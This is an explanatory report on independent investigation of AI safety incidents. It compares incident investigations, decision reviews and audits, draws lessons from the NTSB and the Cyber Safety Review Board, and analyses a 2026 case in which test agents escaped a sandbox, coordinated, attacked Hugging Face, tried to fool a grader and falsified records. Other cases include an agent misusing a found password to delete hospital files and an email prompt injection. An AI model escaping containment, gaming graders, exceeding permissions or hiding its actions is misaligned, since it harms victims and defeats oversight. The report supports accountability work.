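# Outside review of AI developers' safety incidents: investigating cases, judging decisions and auditing patterns

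## What it means for outsiders to review an AI safety failure

In an outside review of an AI safety failure, people who do not work for the company that built the system examine the failure. Such a failure, or *safety incident*, is an event in which an AI system, or a developer's handling of one, caused serious harm, or in which a system escaped its intended limits in a way that could have caused serious harm. According to OpenAI, for example, models it was testing for hacking ability got around the controls that isolated them from the internet in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

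*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident. The EU AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, define incidents by harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses. The wider definition suits outside review better, because an agent that breaks out of a test leaves much the same evidence whether it does a little damage or a lot.

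A *frontier developer*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. These companies build *agents*, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answers a person still has to act on, an agent can act by itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that had remote access to a user's machine and altered the system until the computer no longer worked.

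### What an incident leaves behind, and who has it

Reviewers would naturally start with the *transcript*, the stored record of an agent's run, which includes its messages, actions and often its written reasoning. A transcript can show that an agent opened a web page containing hidden instructions and then changed course. The written reasoning is especially useful because models have sometimes spelled out a plan to cheat before cheating. But Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

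System logs cover the software around the model, which passes it instructions, filters its output and connects it to tools. They matter because the model may not be the part that failed. If that software drops half the error messages, a coding agent will miss a bug it could have fixed, and someone who read only the transcript would probably blame the model.

Training data and training records can help explain why a model behaves as it does, but even the developer may struggle to interpret them. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, the company could say only that several changes might have combined to cause the flattery, though each had looked beneficial alone.

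Reviewers can also read internal messages to find out who saw a warning and when, and interview staff who may remember reasons that nobody wrote down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, presents aviation as the model for this, since air accident investigators almost always look beyond the technical failure to the maintenance schedules, training and communication that allowed it. The equivalent at an AI company would be to examine how staff approved a risky test or handled an alert.

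The model itself is also evidence, because investigators can run it again under changed conditions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", explains that this is useful because a harmful action does not by itself show that a model was knowingly working against its developer, and because researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Investigators need access to the model to rerun it, however, and OpenAI says the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype for internal use only.

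The developer holds nearly all of this because the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the developer's software writes the logs. A business that deploys someone else's model will have some prompts and tool records of its own. The public has very little. For example, researchers found in 2025 that one malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to find out.

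Some evidence also disappears fast. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they decay. The working memory of the chips that run the model goes first, since the next request may overwrite it. The context window, the full text the model had when it acted, goes next and usually vanishes with the request unless someone logged it. The model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data are among the most stable. These are often the best evidence of where a fault came from, but they usually stay with the developer, so the party that suffers the harm tends to be the least able to find out what caused it.

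Retention policies further shorten the time available to collect evidence. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no storage. There are good privacy reasons for these limits, but if nobody notices an incident for six weeks, the transcript may be gone.

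An invented case from Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrates how access affects what a reviewer can conclude. A financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples, with high confidence. The firm, which has logs but no access to the model, reaches a finding of medium confidence. A regulator who sees only the assistant's outputs can show that it behaved badly but cannot separate the possible causes, and by then the developer has updated the model. The example is tidy, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that nobody has yet tested their method on a body of real investigations. They also don't mention that the developer, which makes the high-confidence finding, has the most to lose.

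### Three forms of review

An *incident investigation* reconstructs one event to establish what happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat. In a *decision review*, an outside body judges whether a particular company decision met a stated standard. This is usually called adjudication when the body issues a ruling. A *pattern audit*, or systemic audit, examines many incidents, records or controls to find how often failures occur and what they have in common.

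American police oversight has a similar division and a much longer record. *Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement* (De Angelis, Rosenthal and Buchner, 2016) sorts oversight bodies into investigation-focused, review-focused and auditor or monitor models. *Models of Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement*, a guide from NACOLE, the association of such bodies, reports that nearly 62% of the US agencies are review-focused. In the basic form of this model, community members check the quality of misconduct investigations that the police have already finished. Agencies that employ their own investigators cost the most and are the most likely to have subpoena power, which lets them compel documents and witnesses. Auditors and monitors, who look for trends and weak policies, cost less than investigative agencies but more than review-focused ones. The match with AI is loose, because a police review board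 mostly checks someone else's investigation, while a decision review of an AI company may have no earlier investigation to check. Even so, establishing what happened from primary evidence is probably the most expensive kind of AI review too, and the kind that needs the most access.

| | Incident investigation | Decision review | Pattern audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit examined | One event | One company decision | Many incidents, records or controls |
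| Question asked | What happened, why, and what would prevent a repeat? | Did the decision meet the standard? | How often do failures occur, and what do they share? |
| Standard applied | Whether the causal account fits all the evidence | A company policy, a law or a professional norm | One definition of failure for every record |
| Evidence needed | Transcripts, logs, training records, interviews, the model | The policy in force, internal messages, what staff knew at the time | A complete set of records or a fair sample |
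| Typical output | A causal account with recommendations | A finding or ruling | Rates, recurring causes, weak controls |
| Characteristic blind spot | Whether the event was typical | Whether the standard was any good | Why a given case happened, and cases that nobody recorded |

Reviewers need to choose their standard most carefully in a decision review. NACOLE's *What are the benefits of police oversight?* describes how police monitors check whether an internal investigation was timely, thorough and objective. They then ask whether the facts prove a breach of policy, which usually means showing that a breach was more likely than not. This works because police departments have written rules. If an AI company has no rule covering the decision, reviewers must borrow a standard or make one up, and the company can fairly object that it never agreed to it.

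This invented incident could be reviewed in all three ways. A hospital group uses a developer's agent to look after its servers. One night a technician asks the agent to free up disk space. The agent lacks permission to delete the largest files, but it finds an administrator's password in an old configuration file, logs in with it, and deletes the surgical schedule and its backups. The hospital cancels two days of operations. Three weeks earlier, the developer's monitoring system had raised an alert when the same agent used a password it had found at an accounting firm. An employee investigated, saw that the firm had lost nothing, and closed the alert.

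Incident investigators reconstruct what happened that night. They find that training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks and seldom penalised it for using passwords it had not been given. They recommend a technical block on using such passwords, which would have protected the schedule.

A decision review instead examines how the employee handled the closed alert. Under the developer's policy, staff were to warn other customers only if an alert involved actual loss. This one did not, so the reviewers find that the employee met the standard.

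The auditors collect six months of alerts, 3,000 in all, and count 90 in which an agent used a password nobody had assigned to it. Staff closed 84 of them without telling any customer. The monthly count of these alerts tripled after a model update in the spring.

So the training was faulty, the employee did nothing wrong, and the policy was bad. All three findings are correct. But a company that had commissioned only the decision review could have truthfully announced that outside reviewers had cleared it. The other two reviews could not have replaced each other either. A reviewer can't learn about the other alerts from one night's transcript, and an auditor with two lines on each of 3,000 alerts can't explain why the agent went looking for a password.

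In practice, these forms of review overlap. NACOLE notes that police oversight bodies increasingly combine functions, and an investigator who asks why nobody acted on an alert is already doing part of a decision review.

### Ways of getting at the evidence

*Statutory access* is a legal right to demand documents, data, testimony or entry, enforceable by a court or a penalty. *Access by consent* is granted by the company, usually by contract, and the company can limit or end it. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. Filing such a report does not by itself give an outside reviewer access to the company's files.

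Outside reviewers of frontier developers have mostly worked with the developers' consent. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessments as something its member firms carry out "where appropriate", which lets the firms decide when that is. In July 2026 METR, a US nonprofit that tests frontier models and has investigated incidents at AI companies, published its view of what a thorough outside investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The developer controls all of this access, and METR cannot compel it to grant any.

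There are other routes, and a company can close few of them on its own:

- Victims and other third parties keep their own records: Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.
- Staff disclose things: a senator's questions to OpenAI, on Capitol Releases (2026), quote an employee who told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally.
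- Court proceedings can force a company to hand documents to the other side, though often years later and sometimes under seal.
- Legislators can inquire: Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident, as IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports.
- Anyone can test a public model, but the developer may have changed it since the incident, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an outsider usually has no way to check.

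### The parts of independence

A review's independence has at least four parts, and the same review can be strong on one and weak on another.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at about $400,000. Reviewers who refuse fees have to find money elsewhere, and Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable and too small for the job. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. This would make reviewers less dependent on any one company, although the industry would still be paying them.

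The scope of a review, meaning the dates, systems and questions it may examine, can matter more than its funding. OpenAI set the dates for METR's work, and METR could not examine OpenAI's response to the incident. In the hospital case, even honest and well-funded investigators could not have examined the earlier alert if their scope had covered only the night of the deletion.

When access depends on a company's consent, the company also picks the reviewers. OpenAI brought in the research group Redwood Research, the security firm CrowdStrike and METR. Nothing suggests that it chose them for leniency, but a company will have some idea of which reviewers are likely to be lenient, and reviewers have a reason to be lenient if they hope to be invited back.

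Finally, reviews differ in who controls publication. A *redaction right* lets the company remove material from a report before publication. The most restrictive arrangement is a confidentiality agreement that covers everything. METR worked under one in its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Partly for that reason, METR asks readers of *Clarifying METR's auditing role* not to regard those tests as audits. Terms have since improved. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published reports on unreleased models independently of their developers. METR says that the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) allowed more editorial independence than outside evaluators had previously had. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could describe the scope and terms of its engagement,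 and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR could also state at the top of its report whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions.

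## Accident boards with and without legal powers: the NTSB and the Cyber Safety Review Board

OpenAI decided how much METR could see of the Hugging Face incident. Critics of such arrangements often point to two US government boards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and can force companies to hand over evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board studied major hacking incidents until January 2025. It was modeled on the NTSB, as *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) notes, but it never had the NTSB's legal powers and had to rely on companies' cooperation.

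### How the NTSB investigates a crash

Congress set up the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it independent in 1974. The separation mattered because the 1974 act also authorised the board to evaluate the government agencies involved in transportation safety, including the department. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the agency had investigated about 153,000 US aviation accidents and incidents by September 2025, when it had 416 employees.

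Federal regulations require an airline to tell the NTSB immediately about any accident, and about certain serious incidents that fall short of one, such as a fire in flight. The airline must also preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its own records until investigators take custody of them. An investigator-in-charge then leads a team that splits into groups on subjects such as engines, air traffic control and human performance. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report, with facts but no cause, within about a month. The groups go on to test parts, extract data from the recorders and interview witnesses, and their factual reports go into a public file. In a major case the board also holds a hearing with sworn testimony. Staff then draft an analysis, and the board's members vote in public on the findings, the probable cause and the safety recommendations. The final report often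 comes more than a year after the accident.

Under title 49 of the US Code, NTSB investigators who show their credentials and a written notice may enter the property where an accident happened or where the wreckage lies. They may inspect related records, processes and facilities at reasonable hours, and test the aircraft and its parts. The board can also subpoena witnesses and documents, and go to federal court if anyone refuses, so the airline does not choose which dates, systems or questions the investigation covers.

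The NTSB has about 400 staff and can't employ an expert on every engine, so under the *party system* it invites organisations whose staff or products were involved in the accident to supply technical specialists. The parties are typically the manufacturer, the engine maker, the airline and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, takes part by right. The parties' specialists join the working groups and help collect the facts, and each party may propose findings at the end. Parties take no part in the board's analysis or vote, and they may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them.

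The conflict of interest in letting a manufacturer help investigate its own product is tolerable for two reasons. First, the other parties often have opposing interests. An airline, for example, would much rather the cause be a defective engine than careless mechanics. Second, the NTSB can continue without a party's goodwill. In June 2024, a Boeing executive gave reporters non-public details of the investigation into a door panel that had blown off a 737 MAX 9. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information the other parties were receiving and said it would subpoena the company to appear at the hearing.

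NTSB investigators look for causes and leave liability to the courts. Federal regulations describe their work as fact-finding that has no opposing sides and does not aim to determine blame. Congress barred litigants from using any part of the board's own report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims who sue may still use the investigators' factual reports and question investigators about facts, though not about opinions, but they have to prove the cause with their own experts. Keeping the board's conclusions from juries is meant to help people talk more freely. The protection is only partial, because a mechanic's admission may well appear in the factual reports. When the board gives a pilot's mistake as the "probable cause," most readers will still take that as blame.

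### Fifty recommendations and a divided Congress

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines Flight 5342 near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB's investigation went about as well as an investigation can. In March the board issued urgent recommendations about the surrounding airspace, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. That summer it held a hearing that lasted 33 hours over three days. It finished the investigation around the first anniversary of the crash and made 50 recommendations.

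None of the 50 recommendations was binding, because the NTSB may not regulate anyone or start enforcement action. One of them concerned ADS-B In. Aircraft in crowded airspace must already broadcast their positions with ADS-B Out equipment, and ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and warns pilots about nearby traffic. The NTSB already knew of the hazard and had been recommending ADS-B In for 17 years, since 2008, without persuading the FAA to require it, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*.

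Congress then argued over how much of the advice to enact. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required ADS-B In, but the bill fell one vote short in the House after the Pentagon withdrew its support. Transport Topics (2026) reported that House leaders believed their own bill, the ALERT Act, effectively addressed all 50 recommendations. In February, however, the NTSB (2026) told them that the bill would leave many of its recommendations unimplemented, including the one on ADS-B In. The committees rewrote the bill, and in March the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) accepted that the new text would require actions that, once completed, would address its recommendations. The House passed the bill, but leading senators still thought it too weak.

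In July the board's chairwoman complained that the country was no closer to closing many of the gaps behind the crash, and that Congress had left for its summer recess without a final bill (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). On November 17 the two chambers agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reported in December that the chambers had still not settled the rules for military aircraft, although one of the two aircraft in the collision was a military helicopter.

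The recommendations had some effect. NDTV's *US Congress Agrees On Civilian Plane Locator Mandate After 2025 Midair Collision* reports that the FAA has stopped controllers near the airport from relying only on pilots to see and avoid each other. The Army postponed its return to training flights there after lawmakers and the NTSB objected. The list of 50 recommendations also gave everyone a public standard for judging each bill, and the House committees rewrote theirs when the NTSB said that it fell short. But the NTSB had only influence over these decisions, and it still had to lobby for the remedy despite nearly 60 years of authority and every legal power to find out what happened.

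### A board that could only ask

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, and its first members, drawn from government and industry, took their seats in February 2022. According to Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, the board had no subpoena power and could review only cases assigned by the president, the secretary of homeland security or the head of the federal cyber defence agency, CISA. It completed three reviews, and people cite the third as a model for AI.

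That review concerned stolen email. When someone logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a token, a sort of digital pass, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens. In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen key to read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for government and business accounts too. The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed, through its own alert built on a detailed access log that Microsoft sold as a premium extra.

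The Cyber Safety Review Board published its account in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft gave the board extensive briefings and written answers, and the board's leaders thanked it for its full cooperation. Some of what Microsoft disclosed was embarrassing, for instance that it had been replacing its consumer signing keys by hand, had stopped altogether in 2021 after the process led to a major outage, and had no automatic alert to warn staff about old keys. It also described the 46 theories its staff had drawn up about how a key was stolen, which ranged from a malicious insider to a quantum computer.

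Microsoft did not have the logs to show how or when the hackers took the key, so the board could not tell which theory was right or whether the hackers had taken other keys. It also heard that, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, the intrusion may have started earlier than the company had published. Outsiders could do little to fill these gaps. CISA rebuilt part of the attack in a test account, but it could not forge a token without the stolen key. British investigators had trouble verifying Microsoft's claims about earlier activity because the British victims had not bought the premium logs.

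A subpoena probably wouldn't have helped the board answer the main question, because a court can't order a company to produce logs it never kept. Compulsory powers might have helped the board check whether Microsoft had left anything out. The board had no independent way to do this, and much of its technical narrative relies on meetings with the company.

The board's questions did lead Microsoft to correct one public error. In September 2023 the company had published a blog post saying that the key was probably stolen from a snapshot of a crashed system. Soon afterwards its staff realised that they had found no snapshot containing the key. Microsoft admitted the error to the board in November but called it "not material" and left the post uncorrected. When the board asked about its plans, the company replied that describing them would reveal privileged legal advice, a claim that might have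 defeated even a subpoena. It corrected the post on March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the board and just as the review was ending.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It had no official standard for a cloud company's security culture, so it compared Microsoft with its competitors. It interviewed Google, Amazon and Oracle about how they protected their keys and tokens, and found that they had controls that Microsoft lacked. This comparison is persuasive because a company can't easily call a precaution unrealistic when its rivals already take it. The board also counted a separate Russian intrusion, disclosed in January 2024, as evidence of the bad culture. This ground is weaker, because the board acknowledged that the intrusion was outside the scope of its review.

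It is hard to say how much changed as a result. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, praised Microsoft's efforts to improve its security and mentioned its Secure Future Initiative. But Joyce sat on the board and wrote within days of the report's release, and Microsoft had announced the initiative the previous November.

The board's handling of conflicts of interest is not very clear either. Twelve members took part in the Microsoft review, eight of them officials and four from outside government. The four served as special government employees in a personal capacity, and none worked for Microsoft or for the rival cloud companies that the board interviewed. Heather Adkins of Google, the board's first deputy chair, is not listed among the twelve, which suggests that she recused herself, though the report doesn't say so. Hanson reports that in 2025 Representative Andrew Garbarino, a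 Republican, complained that the board had no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. People mostly worried about the industry members, but the officials also had a conflict, because CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency each had a representative on the board and had all helped respond to the intrusion under review.

On January 20, 2025, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of every advisory committee in the department, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a memo that described the move as part of a commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telecommunications networks. Nine days after the dismissals, Senator Gary Peters protested in a letter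 from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). A list attached to the letter shows that Congress had created many of the other committees by statute, while the review board existed only under the executive order. Members of the statutory committees lost their seats too, but the law requires the department to have those committees. No statute required it to revive the board, whose seats were still empty in November 2026.

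### The argument over an "NTSB for AI"

Lauren Zabierek, a former CISA official quoted by Hanson, says that after a plane crash, investigators find the root cause, share what they learned and change the standards, but that software "has no standing equivalent." *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey has proposed a board for AI-driven hacks that would have subpoena power and, like the NTSB, would not assign liability. The gap is real, but whether an aviation model would fill it depends on how closely AI failures resemble plane crashes.

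Unlike a plane crash, an AI agent's break-in can go unnoticed by everyone involved, including the developer. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by the Australian government's social services agency in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. Australia's prime minister said the company first told him on September 10, in a message to a general government inbox, according to Johnson. An airline must report an accident immediately, but that rule works only if the airline knows it has had one. An AI board would therefore depend on how well companies monitor their own agents, and the company with the worst monitoring would have the fewest incidents to report.

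An AI board could handle a large number of cases by investigating selectively, as the NTSB does. Serious airline crashes are rare, but the NTSB takes on more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year across all forms of transport. It investigates every civil aviation accident but only some highway crashes. Setting a threshold for investigation would be harder for an AI board, because near misses by agents are harder to count than deaths or wrecked aircraft.

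Aviation and AI differ more in their evidence. Police can guard wreckage, and it is hard to alter without leaving marks. A developer's staff can edit the records of an AI incident, and a routine deletion schedule may already have removed them. Crash investigators need company records too, and those can also be missing. In the door panel case, Boeing could find no paperwork on who had removed and refitted the panel at its factory, and it had recorded over the security video. Aviation's main advantage is the flight recorder, which regulators made compulsory so that the evidence would exist however well the airline kept its own records. The Cyber Safety Review Board similarly recommended that cloud companies log all access to their most sensitive keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires. An AI board would need a rule like this in force well before an incident, because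 otherwise its subpoenas would often come too late to obtain the records.

Trade secrets are a more manageable problem, at least legally. When the NTSB wants to publish confidential business information to protect health and safety, the law generally requires it to let the company comment first. The board then decides whether to publish, whereas METR had to leave most such decisions to OpenAI. But an AI board would hold more dangerous secrets than the NTSB does. Anyone who copied a model's weights would have the entire model, whereas someone who stole a turbine blade would still be far from having an engine. A precise account of how an agent broke out of a test could help another agent do the same. An AI board would probably have to go to the company's premises to examine the most sensitive material, and publish less detail than crash investigators do.

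The party system would be harder to apply to AI. It works partly because the manufacturer, the airline and the union each know part of what happened and would each prefer a different conclusion. When a developer's model escapes from the developer's own test, one company made the model, designed the test, ran the software and kept the logs. A victim such as Hugging Face could be a second party, with good evidence about its own systems, but it would know little about how the model was trained. Rival developers have the expertise but also a commercial interest in the result, so Garbarino's complaint would apply to them more strongly than it did to the cyber board.

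Crash investigators can also compare a failed part with the specification that the regulator approved. Much of what matters in AI has no such specification. For the ordinary engineering around a model, such as network isolation, passwords and alerts, a board could compare companies, as the cyber board did. That method fails if every company has the same weakness. No developer can reliably train a model never to work around its restrictions, so a finding that one company's training was no worse than its rivals' would offer little reassurance.

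AI investigators could get better evidence of cause than crash investigators usually do, because they could rerun a failed model a thousand times with varied instructions and count how often it misbehaved. The NTSB cannot crash the same aircraft again, so it relies on simulators and tests of parts. AI investigators would need the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, and a reasonable copy of the systems it had touched. Some of those may no longer exist, and CISA's failure to reproduce the forged token shows that one missing piece can prevent the most important step. Congress wrote the NTSB's powers for property, records and aircraft parts, so a law that copied them for AI would have to add a right to run the model.

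## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident with none of the NTSB's powers, and they could not run the model that did most of the damage. But OpenAI let them analyse more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so the case is a good test of how much investigators can learn when they rely on the developer's consent.

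### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent tries to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of an unusually persistent internal research model, and that the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

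Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified vulnerability gives no way in. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these make up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. On July 8, agents began leaving messages for one another on a server that supplied them all with software packages. Over the next five days, they used previously unknown software flaws, and passwords left exposed online, to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, where they copied private data and code.

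Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, blamed an autonomous AI agent system but did not name the system's owner. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's servers led the company to investigate and find stolen Hugging Face credentials, which it asked Hugging Face to revoke. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them, which is how OpenAI found out that it was the attacker, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

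OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21 and quickly came under pressure to explain it. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (2026), a spokesperson promised a technical report once the company had finished a review with outside advisers. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence and to release the details of the incident for the industry to study. On July 29 OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood.

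### Seven questions and three visits

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. The first six resemble questions in the general framework METR had published a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh and set the dates, June 26 to July 13, which it says run from the first time an agent gained administrator access to the package server until the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face.

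The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators arrived on the evening of July 29 and started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the agents' message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a copy of the whole board. They had to write their first draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent it to the investigators' accounts the next morning. In the version they submitted that evening, they said they could not draw confident conclusions because they were unsure how OpenAI had assembled the datasets and how much was missing.

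On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the broader data they would need to be more confident that they had seen everything relevant. They offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need much more time to reconstruct the full data.

During the second visit, on August 5 and 6, OpenAI explained that it had found the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Such a search tends to miss agents that organised others or did the groundwork. To see how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that wrote those 15. They found three, and OpenAI later found six with a more thorough search. OpenAI then ran a similar test on about 300 attack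 messages, traced a quarter of them, and concluded that the investigators had been working with roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back. A sample of 15 is tiny, and the results of the two searches differed by a factor of two, but either result meant that most of the evidence was missing. This test probably did more for the investigators' access than anything in their agreement. OpenAI had just passed up the chance to provide fuller data, and readers of the report would now learn how little of the evidence the investigators had seen.

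On August 15 and 16 the team received 1,196 transcripts, some of which it already had. This time OpenAI had used one simple search for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board's location. This brought the total to about 1,300. Over the three visits the team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
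|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | About 285, with roughly 30% of the relevant activity | How agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of message they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300, with a little over 90% of the activity on the board | How the agents' joint projects developed, who gave orders to whom, and that agents had falsified some records |

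For example, the word PHASEONE kept coming up in the messages, and for the first two visits the investigators thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was usually the name of a particular agent, which had sent hundreds of work assignments to other agents.

### What the agents were after

By METR's count, about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by July 13. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never joined the board. But of 533 agents that had spent at least four hours there when the attack started, more than 90% soon took part in it.

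METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI describes the attack roughly as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The agents already had the answers, because within hours of starting the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they concluded from it that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using a grader of that kind, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

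This finding matters for preventing a repeat, because keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the motive. It depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which can mislead, but their conduct supports it, since they did things that would be little use to an agent that only lacked an answer. They carried on for days after they had the flags, and before the attack they spent most of their joint effort on swapping the target program for an easier one, altering records or interfering with the grading.

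Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

### What a sample of 100 messages can show

On the third visit the investigators repeated their test of completeness. They drew 100 messages at random from those of July 7 to 13, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found an agent that had probably written the message, or had written a script that did, but not the exact action. In most of these cases the end of the transcript was missing or a reset of the agent's computer had wiped part of the record. One message remained untraced. (There is a small slip somewhere, because the rows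 in the appendix add up to 101.)

METR concluded that the agents whose transcripts it held were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded "a bit over 90%" of that activity.

If the sample was random and the tracing was right, 99 successes out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 94.6% to 99.97%. This is the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the result. Suppose the true share were exactly 95%. The chance of at most one failure in 100 would then be

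0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.006 + 0.031 = 0.037,

or about 4%. So "over 95%" is a fair reading, while "well over" goes a little beyond what the sample can support by itself. For 93 out of 100, the interval is about 86% to 97%. If the transcripts recorded only 90% of the activity, a result of 93 or better would still come up about one time in five. "A bit over 90%" is a reasonable best guess, then, but the true figure could easily be 88%.

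The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, so even a small percentage can be a large number of messages. If the share without a known author were at the top of its interval, around 5.4%, that would be about 3,400 messages.

The bigger difficulty is that METR sampled messages, so agents that wrote little are barely represented. If 100 agents were missing from the transcripts and each had posted five messages, they would account for 500 of the 63,000 messages, or 0.8%. A random sample of 100 messages would most likely include one of theirs or none, which would look just like METR's result. Agents that only read the board could not appear in the sample.

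Besides the main board, the agents used several other channels, some on the same package server and some on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the package server. METR thought this estimate fitted what it had seen but did not check it carefully.

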